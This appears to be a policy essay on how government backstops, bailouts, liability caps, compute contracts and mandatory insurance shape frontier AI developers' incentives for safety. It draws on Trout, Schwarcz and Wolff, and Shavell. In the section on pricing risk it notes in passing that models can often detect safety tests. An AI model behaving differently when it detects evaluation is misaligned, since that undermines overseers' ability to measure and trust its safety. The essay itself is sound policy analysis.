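| Public relief to victims | None, if the government reclaims the money from the developer | None, on the same condition |
| Legal limit on claims | Care falls, if the limit is below what the developer could pay | Building rises, on the same condition |

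Relief to victims is the least harmful form of backstop, as long as the government then takes whatever assets the developer has left. If the government forgave the developer's debt, it would be rescuing the company.

A legal limit on liability can protect owners from losing much more than the damages it removes. If the law capped claims at $10 billion, the developer with $40 billion in assets would save $30 billion in damages. It would also stay solvent, so its owners would keep the $100 billion of future profits, provided that customers and regulators let it keep operating. The owners would then stand to lose $10 billion instead of $140 billion, and the safeguard would be worth only $100 million to them. A cap of $50 billion would not change what they stand to lose in this disaster, because the company would run out of money before reaching the cap.

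A guarantee for lenders mainly affects how much a developer builds. Suppose a data centre needs $50 billion of chips and would earn $3.5 billion a year before interest. At a 9% rate, interest would be $4.5 billion a year and the project would lose money. If a government guarantee lowered the rate to 5%, interest would be $2.5 billion and the project would go ahead. Lenders might also advance 90% of the price instead of 60%, so the owners would put in $5 billion instead of $20 billion and have less to lose if the project failed.

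A government guarantee on loans that a company had already spent would not change how careful the company had been or what it had built. It would only protect the investors who made the loans, unless other lenders took it as a sign of what to expect next time.

### Whether a disaster would force the state's hand

Trout gives two conditions for charity hazard at frontier developers. The possible disaster must be large enough to force an emergency response, and people must see the industry as so important to the economy or national security that the government would prop it up. He thinks the risk of biological weapons or critical infrastructure failures meets the first condition until someone can rule them out. The second looks more and more likely to be met, because administrations of both parties increasingly treat AI as critical.

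A large disaster is enough to bring relief for victims, whether or not anyone needs the developer. A rescue of the company also depends on the second condition, indispensability. Trout's test for that seems too easy to pass because it applies to the whole industry, which can be indispensable even if each company in it is replaceable. If one of five similar developers failed, most of its customers could move to the other four. The case for a rescue would be stronger if the disaster had also discredited the competitors' models, or if the company's debts threatened its lenders.

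Trout also counts less obvious forms of help, such as emergency teams that contain the damage and favourable loans or contracts that help an important industry recover. His main example is the 2010 *Deepwater Horizon* oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. After what he calls a cursory look, he concludes that the responsible companies received little charity but did rely on the government's emergency services and funds, even if they later repaid the cost. An escaped AI model might be harder to trace to one company than an oil leak, and it might cause more damage than the company could repay.

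Trout argues that bailouts and crackdowns partly exclude each other, so anyone who expects a crackdown after an AI disaster should expect less charity hazard. He describes how public anger and new regulation hurt the American nuclear industry after Three Mile Island and the Japanese one after the 2011 Fukushima accident. Japan shut nearly all its reactors for several years. The export controls on Fable 5 in June 2026 are some evidence for his view, since officials reacted to a reported weakness by restricting the model.

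But a government could ban a type of model and still lend the developer money to pay its debts. A crackdown would also hurt careful companies. If it cost five developers $20 billion each and only one had been careless, that one would bear only a fifth of the industry's loss.

### OpenAI's "backstop"

The best-known dispute over a federal backstop for AI was about loans. On 5 November 2025, Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, described a government guarantee that would lower the cost of financing chips and let companies borrow more against them, as KION reported. Asked whether she meant a federal backstop for chip investment, she answered "Exactly", according to a letter to OpenAI from Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026).

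Friar corrected herself that night, writing that OpenAI was not seeking a government backstop for its infrastructure commitments and that the word "backstop" had "muddied the point", according to Quartz's *OpenAI walks back remarks about government support for its AI spending spree*. The next day Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the company neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres, and that taxpayers should not rescue companies that make bad decisions. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, posted that there would be "no federal bailout of AI". Bloomberg Government's *Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar* (2025) reported that unnamed officials confirmed the idea was not under consideration.

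Warren was not satisfied, partly because OpenAI had sent a letter to the White House nine days before Friar's interview. In it, the company asked for a wider tax credit, and for grants, loans or loan guarantees to expand American manufacturing, including of the grid equipment that data centres need. Altman called the tax credit "super different than loan guarantees to OpenAI", according to Business Day (2025). His denial is technically consistent with the letter, since he ruled out guarantees for OpenAI's own data centres and the letter was about manufacturing. But as Warren points out, OpenAI would still benefit if its suppliers could borrow more cheaply.

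The guarantee Friar described would have repaid banks if a company could not pay for its chips. It could have cost taxpayers money even without an accident, for example if customers bought less AI than investors had hoped. It would have paid nothing to a hospital that an AI model had attacked. Cover for harm to others would pay the hospital and not the banks. Opposition to Friar's idea is therefore weak evidence about whether Washington would refuse to help after a catastrophe.

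Three weeks before the dispute, Altman had made a comment that was closer to charity hazard. In Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025), the economist Tyler Cowen asked whether the government would end up insuring AI companies as it does nuclear plants. Altman replied that, given the size of AI's likely economic impact, "the government ends up as the insurer of last resort", though he did not want it to write the policies. He was not asking for support, but charity hazard requires only a prediction like this one.

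### Limits on what victims can claim

In its March 2026 framework for national AI legislation, the White House asked Congress to stop states from penalising developers when other people use their models to break the law. Mondaq (2026) compares this to Section 230, the law that shields websites from liability for what their users post. But the framework would not give developers full immunity, because states could still enforce general laws, such as those on fraud and consumer protection. The framework refers to penalties, and it is unclear whether victims could still sue for damages.

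If Congress did block such lawsuits, a developer would have less financial reason to stop criminals from using its model to design a weapon, but as much reason as before to stop the model from escaping. It might therefore move money from misuse filters to security, even if the filters prevented more harm.

The administration sounded different in September, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a House committee that AI companies were asking for a liability exemption and should not get one. He said holding them responsible was the best way to make AI safe. FedScoop's *Treasury’s Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs* notes that Anthropic's Dario Amodei had just asked for a narrow waiver covering safety conversations between competitors, and that OpenAI had earlier backed an Illinois bill to limit liability for AI harms. Bessent's accusation therefore fits OpenAI's record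 better than Amodei's request. By October, Congress seemed unlikely to settle the question soon, according to a Mondaq article.

Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* reports that some unnamed people in the industry have also called for a federal liability backstop. It reports that specialist insurers put the potential liabilities of the biggest AI companies at tens or even hundreds of billions of dollars, while the reinsurer Munich Re offers at most $50 million of cover for errors by AI models. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, thinks the largest developers would buy billions of dollars of cover if anyone sold it.

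If he is right, developers cannot be relying entirely on a free rescue. But he sells insurance, and they may want a policy mainly to reassure regulators and investors. RedState's *Are AI Companies Warning Us About AI, or Negotiating With Government?* (2026) raises the opposite possibility, that the companies' warnings about AI are meant to help them gain too-big-to-fail status and relief from liability. However, the companies' public requests are too varied to show a common plan.

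### Compute contracts and the cost of pausing

Large debts can make a rescue more likely and make it harder for a developer to stop. In its public filing of 26 October 2026, Anthropic disclosed compute commitments running to 2045 but blacked out the total (IBTimes UK, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*, 2026). The contracts it named add up to roughly $637 billion, according to Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026). Two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed in an amended filing a total of $900.9 billion in purchases and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, with $70.7 billion due in the year to September 2027 (Observer, *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey*, 2026).

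Anthropic must pay much of this money even if it leaves the chips idle. Reuters' *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout* reports that an earlier draft of the filing listed at least $518 billion of spending over a decade, about 80% of which Anthropic could not cancel or had to pay regardless of use. If Anthropic uses less compute from Google than it agreed to buy, it owes Google the difference.

An opinion article in Common Dreams argues that these contracts give Anthropic a strong incentive not to pause, even if its own safety researchers recommend it. At $70.7 billion a year, about $8.1 billion would fall due during a six-week pause. The total cost would depend on what the company stopped doing. *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that at most 27% of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to serving customers,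 who wanted more compute than it had. If Anthropic paused training, it could probably use some of the spare chips to serve them. If it had to withdraw its main models, it would lose the revenue from them and still owe the contract payments.

The contracts therefore discourage a recall more than a delay in training. Anthropic has delayed training a powerful new model because of security concerns, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026).

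Anthropic could also survive a short pause. At the end of September it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit (UA.News, *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*, 2026). That would cover two years of payments at the 2027 rate, not counting its other costs. Slow growth would be a bigger problem. Tom's Hardware estimates that payments on Anthropic's five largest compute deals will average $103 billion a year once the suppliers deliver the hardware. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about $17 billion, a rate of $68 billion a year. It needs to sell far more AI, and new models are the obvious way to do that.

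Common Dreams proposes that a public authority be able to pause training or deployment regardless of the developer's contracts. An order under the AEGIS draft would already bind the developer, but the developer might still owe its suppliers money. To remove that financial pressure, the law would also have to suspend the payments. The suppliers would then bear part of the cost of a pause, so they might check a customer's safety before signing a long contract, but they might also lobby against any use of the power.

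### Can a government credibly refuse?

Sacks and Bessent have both ruled out special protection, but neither can bind a future administration. A refusal is more believable if the government can let a company fail without much harm to others. Albergotti (2025) argues in *Why OpenAI won't need a government bailout* that technology companies, unlike banks, are never too big to fail. He is probably right about their products, because customers can often switch.

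He may be wrong about their debts. Warren's letter cites an estimate that OpenAI's partners, including Oracle and CoreWeave, had borrowed almost $100 billion to build data centres for it. If OpenAI stopped paying them, they might be unable to repay their own lenders. In an earlier letter, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2025), she suggested that OpenAI might be tying itself to the government and the wider economy so that officials would have to step in. The debts could force officials to step in even if nobody intended that.

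Trout notes that Congress phased out the government's own cover for nuclear accidents because of charity hazard and made the industry share more of the risk. For AI, Congress could require by law that shareholders lose everything before a developer receives any public money, and have officials prepare to transfer an essential service to new owners. Officials in a crisis would then have an alternative to rescuing the shareholders. They would still be under pressure to protect lenders, so regulators would also need to monitor how much banks and suppliers had at stake in a single developer.

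### What lenders reveal

Loan terms offer some evidence about whether lenders already expect a rescue. In October 2026, a group of banks and the investment firm Blackstone agreed to finance a new company that would buy Broadcom chips and lease them to Anthropic. UA.News reports that if Anthropic defaults and the equipment sells for less than 72.5% of the outstanding debt, Broadcom will pay the difference. If Anthropic defaulted with $40 billion outstanding and the equipment sold for $15 billion, Broadcom would pay $14 billion and the lenders would lose $11 billion. Broadcom could owe up to about $43 billion in total.

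Lenders who were certain of a federal rescue would have had little use for this guarantee. Broadcom also charges for its own risk. Anthropic can cover some of its lease payments by giving Broadcom notes that pay 9% interest, or 13% if it misses certain revenue targets. A creditor that was sure of a rescue would probably accept less. Lenders could still think a rescue is possible, since one that saw a 20% chance of it might want protection in case it didn't come. Supplier guarantees could also make a rescue more likely. Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, a professor at Columbia Business School, warns that they may reduce the risk to individual lenders while concentrating it in the wider financial system.

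A better test would measure how borrowing costs change when a rescue becomes more or less likely. In November 2025, the White House ruled out a bailout. If lenders had been counting on one, the interest rates they demanded from OpenAI's heavily indebted partners should then have risen relative to those for similar companies outside AI. Researchers would have to allow for other news that week, including fears of an AI bubble. They could repeat the comparison whenever an official promised or refused support.

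Even a clear result would mostly concern ordinary business failure. Lenders might expect no help for a developer that ran out of customers but plenty for one that had caused a national emergency. To study the second case, researchers would need the price of something that pays out only after an AI catastrophe, such as the proposed catastrophe bonds, or internal documents showing that a developer assumed public help when deciding how much to spend on safety.

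## Whether insurers can act as regulators of frontier developers

Unlike an expected rescue, an insurance policy comes with conditions. An insurer can inspect a developer, demand safeguards, charge more for riskier models or refuse to cover them. Some scholars therefore think that insurers could act as private regulators, and that insurance can reduce harm even though it also creates moral hazard.

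Insurance has what Trout calls a net regulatory effect when insurers prevent more harm than moral hazard adds. Suppose an uninsured industry causes $100 million of expected harm a year. Insurance makes the companies less careful, which adds $15 million, but insurers' inspections and conditions remove $40 million. Expected harm falls to $75 million, so the net regulatory effect is $25 million. If the insurers had only sent out questionnaires and removed $5 million of harm, expected harm would have risen to $110 million, which is $10 million more than without insurance.

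Liability insurers can act as regulators only where the developer would otherwise have to pay for the harm. Comments published by the Institute for Law & AI (2025) on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* criticise the draft for suggesting that insurance could make companies bear their own costs without liability. If a developer is not liable for a type of harm, it has no liability to insure, and its insurer has no reason to prevent that harm.

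### The dispute

The best-known case for insurers as regulators is Ben-Shahar and Logue's *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012), which argues that insurers have technological advantages in collecting the information that safety rules require, and could create better incentives than the government does. A shorter version, the Cato Institute's *How Insurance Substitutes Regulation*, adds that government regulators on average have no such advantage and are not paid for performance. Car insurance offers some of the best examples. Insurers developed crash tests long before the American road safety agency did, and they lobbied for compulsory airbags. Trout also cites a recent study of drivers who let their insurer monitor them in return for a possible discount. These drivers were already safer than average, and monitoring made them 30% safer.

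Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz argued in 2022 that insurers mostly limit a problem that insurance itself creates. A deductible, for instance, only restores some of the incentive to avoid losses that the policy took away. Many failures support their argument. Trout cites strong evidence of moral hazard from car insurance, and a study of employment insurers that mainly coached employers to avoid being sued, with little attention to how the employers treated their staff.

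Both sides can cite real cases, so more examples would not settle much. In a December 2025 paper, Trout tries to identify when each side is right. He first asks whether companies take too little care without insurance, and then whether insurers have the means and the motive to correct this. He works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which would probably benefit if more companies had to insure AI. He says the company did not fund the research, and his conclusions do not simply follow its interests, since he sees no good case for compulsory insurance against the small product accidents that AI insurers mostly cover today.

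### Where insurance could help

An insurer can improve matters only if companies take less care than society wants. Trout finds that frontier developers probably fall well short of that level for catastrophes that hit outsiders, though the gap is much smaller for accidents that hurt their own customers. He attributes the shortfall to the race for market share, the overconfidence of young companies, and the fact that a developer shares the benefits of its safety research with others.

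Developers also share a reputation. One company's accident could turn the public against the whole industry, as Three Mile Island did with nuclear power, but that company would bear only part of the damage. Each developer therefore has a reason to let the others spend money on safety.

This problem would remain even if every developer meant well. Suppose ten developers independently consider releasing the same kind of dangerous model, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly deciding that it is safe. The chance that at least one releases it is about 40%. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse.

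An insurer that covered every leading developer would have no stake in which of them won the race, but it would pay for an accident at any of them. Trout compares it to a company that insures a whole neighbourhood against fire. A homeowner who makes a house fire-resistant gets nothing for also protecting the houses next door, but the insurer saves money on all of them.

His evidence that developers neglect catastrophic risks is weaker. He cites rushed safety tests, OpenAI's decision to disband a team working on the control of future systems, and a survey in which 70% of machine-learning experts wanted the field to give safety research a higher priority. When the survey's examples of safety research included biased decisions, about as many experts wanted a higher priority, but fewer wanted a much higher one. This difference is consistent with neglect of catastrophic risks, but the survey measured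 opinions about research, not how careful any company is.

### Which insurers make the effort

People in the industry told Trout that policies with limits above about $100 million get disproportionate attention from insurers, because inspecting one large customer costs much less than inspecting a thousand small ones.

In a new market, insurers usually sell small policies, wait for claims and adjust their prices. They cannot learn about catastrophes this way because one claim could ruin them, so they either stay out of the market or study the causes of the risk in advance.

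Trout expects mutuals, like the one that American nuclear utilities own, to be the most effective regulators. A mutual returns any money it saves by preventing accidents to its members, so they have a reason to watch one another. He notes that nearly all the prominent successes of regulation by insurance involved mutuals. He ranks specialised insurers second, such as the pool that covers nuclear plants' liability, because they can afford their own experts.

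A monopoly can also make an insurer a more effective regulator. Suppose a new safety test would cost $10 million to develop and would cut the whole industry's claims by $30 million. One of five equal insurers would save only $6 million, so it would not pay for the test, but a monopoly would save the full $30 million. Competition can also push insurers to ask fewer questions, since a customer that dislikes inspections can switch to another insurer.

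But a monopoly insurer might prefer its customers' safety practices to stay modest. Under ordinary negligence law, courts tend to judge a company against the usual practice in its industry, so every improvement would raise the standard that all the insurer's customers have to meet. A monopoly would also lose some of the experimentation that Trout gives as a reason for using markets, and if the insurer misunderstood the risk, there would be no competitor to show it.

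Trout says that studies of pollution insurance fit his view because they find that insurance has weak or harmful effects on small, frequent pollution and good effects on catastrophic pollution. But he counts leaking storage tanks as catastrophic, although a typical leak in the Michigan study cost far less than his $100 million threshold for a catastrophe. That study therefore provides little evidence about whether insurers do better with catastrophes.

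### What happened in cyber insurance

In October 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security brought experts together to discuss how to expand cyber insurance. Officials hoped that insurers would learn from claims which security measures worked and give discounts to companies that adopted them. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) argue in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* that the market grew but did little to make computer systems safer. Schwarcz also wrote the earlier critique with Abraham.

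Underwriters, the staff who decide whether to insure a customer and at what price, relied mainly on long questionnaires. The questions covered whether a company encrypted its data, updated its software, had a plan for attacks and used multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. A company could truthfully answer yes to all of these while encrypting its data badly or forgetting to protect some old accounts, and few insurers checked for such gaps.

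Most cyber insurers set premiums by a company's revenue and industry, so companies with better security did not pay less. In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), Schwarcz and Wolff add that many insurers avoided more accurate assessments because they feared annoying customers. Insurers' own claims records did not always show which safeguards were in place when an attack succeeded.

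Cyber insurers' loss ratios, meaning claims as a percentage of premiums, looked healthy for years. Insurers generally aim for 40 to 60%. In 2017 the NotPetya attack caused about $3 billion of insured losses, yet the ratio for cyber insurance that year was only 32.4%, according to Trout. Then a wave of ransomware, in which criminals lock a victim's data and demand payment, surprised insurers. Insurers doubled or tripled many customers' premiums, and loss ratios later returned to normal.

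Trout treats the bad years of 2020 and 2021 as a side effect of the pandemic, which insurers had not foreseen. The pandemic can be only part of the explanation, because Schwarcz and Wolff date the start of the wave to 2019.

A healthy loss ratio shows only that insurers charged enough in total. Suppose an insurer charges two companies $1 million each and expects claims of $400,000 from one and $800,000 from the other. Its loss ratio is a healthy 60%, but neither company would lower its premium by becoming safer.

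Trout replies that cyber insurers have recently improved. Many now scan customers' systems continuously for weaknesses, with help from cloud companies, and they have agreed on a few controls that customers must have, including multi-factor authentication. CSIS, however, concludes that the market took about 20 years to mature and never developed a good way to verify customers' security. The record suggests that insurers can enforce simple, easily checked measures but struggle to judge a company's overall security. An AI insurer might likewise be able to require a developer to keep its model weights in a secure facility, but have little idea whether the model itself was safe.

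### The AI insurance market in late 2026

According to Hindustan Times, the insurance broker Aon estimates that over 90% of the AI risk that insurers cover is "silent", meaning that it falls under policies that don't mention AI. Insurers have little reason to study this risk because they have not priced it separately.

Insurers are now preparing to remove generative AI coverage from general liability policies. In January 2026 Verisk, whose standard wording most American commercial insurers use, published optional forms that exclude it. aicentral explains that form CG 40 47 excludes bodily injury and "advertising injury", which includes defamation and some copyright claims, while CG 40 48 excludes only advertising injury. Verisk is considering another exclusion for AI agents.

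CSIS cites an April report in The Information that state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI damage. More than 60 insurers filed for such exclusions in 2026. Insurers may not use the exclusions even if they are approved, and AIG told a regulator that it had no immediate plans to do so. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, has said it will advise clients to leave insurers that use the exclusions.

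A small specialist market is growing alongside the exclusions. The insurer CFC added explicit AI cover to seven types of policy in June 2026, and Beazley asks customers how they manage AI before it will cover them. Munich Re insures the performance of a mortgage-screening AI tool that it tested itself. This comes closest to what supporters of regulation by insurance have in mind, but such policies have limits of only about $25 million to $50 million per customer.

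OpenAI reportedly has about $300 million of insurance cover, a fifth of what Anthropic agreed to pay over pirated books. In a filing quoted by National Law Review, Anthropic warns that it may be unable to buy insurance for some AI liabilities "on commercially reasonable terms, or at all". Catastrophes are the least insured. Trout says existing policies almost certainly exclude war-like acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and failures of critical infrastructure.

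CSIS calls it "regulating by withdrawal" when insurers exclude AI risks from coverage. Exclusions do not create moral hazard, because they leave the whole loss with the company. They may also discourage some businesses from using AI at all. But an insurer that refuses every AI risk gives a developer no reason to become safer, since it refuses careful and careless developers alike.

### One fault, thousands of claims

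Insurers most fear a fault in one model that harms many customers at once. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 businesses for $1 million each, and each business has a 1% chance a year of claiming the full amount. The insurer expects to pay $100 million a year. If the claims are independent, it will almost never pay more than $130 million, so it can hold a modest reserve and charge each customer slightly more than $10,000.

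Now suppose all the businesses use the same AI model, and the only danger is a 1% chance each year that the model fails for everyone. The insurer still pays an average of $100 million a year, but it pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and owes $10 billion in the other. If it could afford to lose only $500 million, it could safely insure just 500 of these businesses.

Adding customers would not reduce the insurer's risk, because each one adds to the losses from the same possible disaster. The insurer could try to spread its policies over businesses that use different models, but three companies supply most of the models that businesses use. This helps explain why specialist policies have low limits. An insurer of ordinary businesses might therefore care a great deal about the safety of a frontier model but have no contract with its developer and no right to inspect it.

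### Two kinds of mandate

Trout concludes that the market will not produce useful insurance for AI catastrophes by itself, because overconfident developers will not want to buy it and insurers will not want to sell it. He therefore recommends that the law require developers to buy it. He thinks the design matters a great deal, and he compares a bad version with a good one.

| | Broad, shallow mandate | Narrow, deep mandate |
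|---|---|---|
| Who must buy | Many developers and businesses that use AI | A few frontier developers |
| What the policy covers | Many harms, including small and frequent ones | Named catastrophes |
| Minimum cover | About $100 million | $2 billion or more |
| Exclusions | Insurers can add many | None for infrastructure failure or for biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological harm |
| Who may provide it | Nearly any insurer | Highly rated insurers, but no pure captives |

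Under the broad mandate, several insurers would compete to sell small policies to thousands of companies. They would probably underprice some policies to win customers, and would study the risk only as claims arrived. They would exclude catastrophes wherever the law let them. Most of the insurance would cover accidents that developers already have good reasons to prevent.

If developers were required to carry insurance, the largest companies would use pure captives, which are insurers owned by the company they insure. Google's premiums to its own captive would stay within the group, and so would the loss after an accident. The captive would have no reason to demand more safety than Google wanted. Smaller developers without captives would have to buy insurance from an outside company, so the requirement would cost them more.

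The narrow mandate would create demand for insurance that hardly exists. Insurers told Trout they might offer a few hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover at a yearly premium of 6 to 10% of the limit. He expects that nobody would offer cover much above $500 million. A mandate for $2 billion of cover could therefore stop frontier development altogether, which he does not want.

His solution is for the government to encourage developers to form a mutual, and to threaten them with a more expensive joint underwriting association if they refuse. In such an association, the state makes insurance companies share a risk they would not take alone. Developers could lend engineers to a mutual to help it understand their models. Requiring the mutual to have a strong credit rating would make it harder for developers to keep premiums too low.

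#### How strong the incentive would be

Even under the narrow mandate, the insurer would bear only a small share of the losses from a very large disaster. In the earlier example, a $500 million safeguard halved a 2% chance of a $100 billion disaster, which reduced society's expected losses by $1 billion. An insurer with a $2 billion limit would save only $20 million in expected claims. A premium that perfectly reflected the insurer's risk would therefore fall by $20 million, and no developer would spend $500 million on the safeguard to save that amount.

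The insurer's power to refuse cover would matter more than its prices. If a developer could not operate without insurance, an insurer could make the safeguard a condition of the policy, however much it cost. A joint underwriting association might do this, since the developer would pay for the safeguard and the insurers would get the $20 million.

A mutual would have less reason to insist on safeguards, because its members would be paying for their own. They would benefit mainly by protecting the industry's reputation. If the members expected a disaster to cost them a total of $100 billion in lost business, a safeguard that cut its chance by one percentage point would be worth $1 billion to them, and they should vote for it if it cost less than that. If they expected the government to protect them, or customers to forgive them, they might not. Trout's case for a mutual therefore depends heavily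 on developers fearing a public backlash. The developers are also competitors, so they might agree on a weak standard that let them all keep racing.

### How quickly developers outgrow insurance

Trout used figures from mid-2025, when investors valued Anthropic at about $60 billion and its annualized revenue was roughly $2 billion. His suggested minimum of $2 billion was about a year of revenue at that rate.

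By the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic was earning that much in less than two weeks. The minimum had fallen to about 1.5% of its cash and short-term investments, and a premium of 10% of the limit would equal roughly one day's revenue.

The required cover could grow with the company, and Trout mentions tying it to how much a developer does. But cover equal to a year of Anthropic's current revenue would be more than three times the most he thinks commercial insurers could provide. Since insurance adds so little to what the richest developers could pay victims, the main reason to require it of them would have to be the inspections and conditions that come with it.

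### Whether insurers can price the risk

Schwarcz and Wolff argue that AI risk will be even harder to price than cybersecurity risk. Companies do not have to report many AI incidents, the technology changes quickly, and few insurers employ anyone who could evaluate a frontier model. As with cybersecurity, insurers would base premiums on a company's size and industry, so developers would not lower their premiums by being safer.

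Trout answers with the history of nuclear power. In the 1970s insurers had very little data, but they estimated that a serious incident would happen about once in every 400 years of operating one reactor. The estimate in the latest government report was once in every 20,000 years. A country with 100 reactors would therefore expect an incident every four years by the insurers' estimate and every 200 years by the government's. The insurers' estimate turned out to be roughly right.

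He also says it is cheaper to stress-test a live AI system than a nuclear plant. That is true, but models can often detect tests. "Serious incidents" at reactors were also common enough for insurers to check their estimate within a few decades. An AI insurer could check its own estimate in a similar way only by collecting near misses and smaller accidents and assuming that these have the same causes as catastrophes.

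Trout's own case studies also suggest that insurers do poorly with dangers they have not recognised. They did reasonably well with those they had, even when they could not measure them precisely. Life insurers had planned for pandemics and coped with COVID-19, while business-interruption insurers had not thought enough about pandemics and lost heavily. AI may produce dangers that nobody has recognised, although Trout fairly points out that governments and markets did not foresee these shocks either.

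Insurers do not need accurate prices to be useful. They can require specific protections before they sell a policy, and even a crude premium that rises with a company's size discourages activity. CSIS would also have governments license independent organisations to check AI systems against agreed standards. This could give insurers information they lack, but the checkers would then have to make the difficult technical judgement. If someone can judge whether a developer is safe, a regulator could use that judgement directly.

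### Lawyers or safeguards

An insurer loses money when its customer has to pay a claim, and some harm never leads to a paid claim. Suppose a developer's expected claims are $20 million. A $5 million safeguard would halve the number of accidents, and a $1 million legal programme would make negligence so hard to prove that half the claims failed. Either would save the insurer $10 million, so it would prefer the legal programme because it costs less, even though only the safeguard would reduce the harm.

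After an attack, cyber insurers sometimes supply lawyers who keep the investigators' findings out of written reports so that nobody can use them in court. Trout accepts that this can prevent even the attacked company from learning what went wrong.

According to Hindustan Times, David Sacks has suggested that an insurer could sometimes refuse to cover a company's executives if staff had reported a safety problem under the industry's voluntary agreement. That might lead executives to fix the problem, but it might also lead them to discourage staff from reporting one, unless the insurer refused coverage only to executives who ignored a report.

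Trout proposes stricter liability for a narrow set of catastrophes. If victims did not have to prove negligence, developers would gain much less by hiding evidence of it, and preventing accidents would become the better investment. He points to the laws of the 1910s that made American employers responsible for injuries at work. Insurers sent in inspectors and safety engineers, and injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945. That is encouraging, but machinery and working conditions also changed over those years, and he does not compare the results with those in places that kept the old law.

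Strict liability can also make customers pay for duplicate insurance through higher prices. Geistfeld points out in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* that many victims already have health or other insurance, so a company's liability insurance often pays for a loss that is already covered. If strict liability greatly increased the number of claims, the extra insurance could cost people more than the added safety was worth. This is a good argument against applying strict liability to every small AI accident. It is weaker against Trout's proposal, because catastrophes would be rare and would often cause losses that ordinary policies exclude.

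### Whether private rules displace public ones

Governments may put off regulating an industry if they think insurers are doing it for them. Schwarcz and Wolff believe this happened with cybersecurity. Congress did not pass a general law on reporting attacks against critical infrastructure until 2022, ten years after the meeting about expanding cyber insurance. They think earlier reporting would have improved the insurance and produced much better evidence about which security measures work.

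Trout takes this concern seriously but argues that private and public rules can support each other. Insurers can try out a safety measure and then ask the government to require it from everyone, as they did with airbags. The threat of new regulation can also keep an industry's own inspectors strict. This works only if the government knows enough to make the threat believable, which it would not if all the expertise had moved to the insurer.

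Trout and his critics both support laws that make developers disclose their safeguards and report incidents, but they disagree about whether insurers would do much with the information. Regulators and insurers would both need it, so legislators can require the reports without settling that disagreement. The reports should go to a public agency as well as to insurers. Officials could then compare accidents at insured companies before and after a mandate, and find out whether the insurers were reducing harm or only charging enough to cover it.

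## Joining access conditions to backstops

A backstop reduces what a developer loses when its model causes a disaster. An access condition gives the developer something else to lose, and the loss comes before any disaster, while the company is still solvent. A government could therefore offer a backstop and try to cancel the moral hazard by denying careless developers compute or permission to release their models. For this to work, the government needs a test that distinguishes careful developers from careless ones, and developers have to believe it will deny access to those who fail.

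### Regulation and liability together

Economists worked out much of the theory in the 1980s, when they asked whether safety regulation and liability should replace or support each other. Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, models parties who each know how much harm they could cause. The regulator knows only the spread of possible harms, so it must require the same minimum care from everyone. That minimum is too strict for the safest parties and too lax for the most dangerous. Liability fits each party better, but it deters less when someone cannot pay for the harm or might never be sued.

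Liability leads a party to take as much care as it would for a harm of *q* × min(*h*, *y*), where *h* is the harm it could cause, *y* is its assets and *q* is the chance that victims sue. When a safety rule also applies, the party spends on care the required minimum or the amount that liability makes worthwhile, whichever is larger.

In Shavell's numerical example, possible harms run from $10,000 to $100,000 and average $55,000. A regulator acting alone should make everyone spend $86.12 on care. When liability also applies, the best minimum is often lower:

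| Assets | Chance of a lawsuit | Best required spending on care |
|---|---|---|
| $80,000 | 90% | $70 |
| $70,000 | 65% | $76 |
| $60,000 | 50% | $86.12 |

In the first row, the threat of lawsuits makes nearly everyone spend more than $70, so the minimum affects only parties who would cause less than about $13,000 of harm. In the last row, nobody expects to pay more than $30,000, which is too little to make anyone spend more than $86.12, so liability adds nothing and spending depends entirely on the regulator.

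A developer with $20 billion in assets that could cause $100 billion of harm is like the parties in the last row. Liability would not make it take more care than a properly set standard requires, so a backstop that starts above $20 billion does not reduce its incentive to take care. A backstop that starts lower weakens liability for accidents the developer could have paid for. Shavell's figures suggest that the government should then raise the required standard too.

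Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) lists four considerations for choosing between liability and regulation: who knows more about the risk, whether the party could pay for the harm, whether it might escape a lawsuit, and what each tool costs to run. Frontier developers know their own models best, which favours liability. But they could not pay for a catastrophe, and victims might struggle to trace an escaped model. Liability costs little until harm occurs, though there are so few frontier developers that inspecting them all would be cheap compared with a disaster.

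The regulator may know more than the parties. Shavell extends his example by adding a danger of $0, $10,000 or $20,000 that is the same for everyone and visible only to the regulator. With assets of $80,000 and a 90% chance of a lawsuit, the best minimum is $0, $70 or $81. An agency that received confidential incident reports from every developer might be in this position. It should tighten the access conditions when the reports look bad, even if each developer thinks its own models are fine.

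Schmitz (2000), in *On the Joint Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, objects that Shavell's case for using both liability and regulation depends on courts repeating the same error. If half of all injurers escape a lawsuit, courts could make the other half pay double. Schmitz proves that if courts make this correction and everyone has the same wealth, using both tools is never better than using the better one alone. Combining them does help when wealth varies, because the minimum safety standard controls poorer injurers while liability controls richer ones.

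That describes AI accidents costing a few billion dollars quite well, since Google could pay for one and a small start-up could not. It is less relevant to the largest catastrophes, which no developer could fully pay for. Doubling the damages would not help with those, because a developer cannot pay more than it has.

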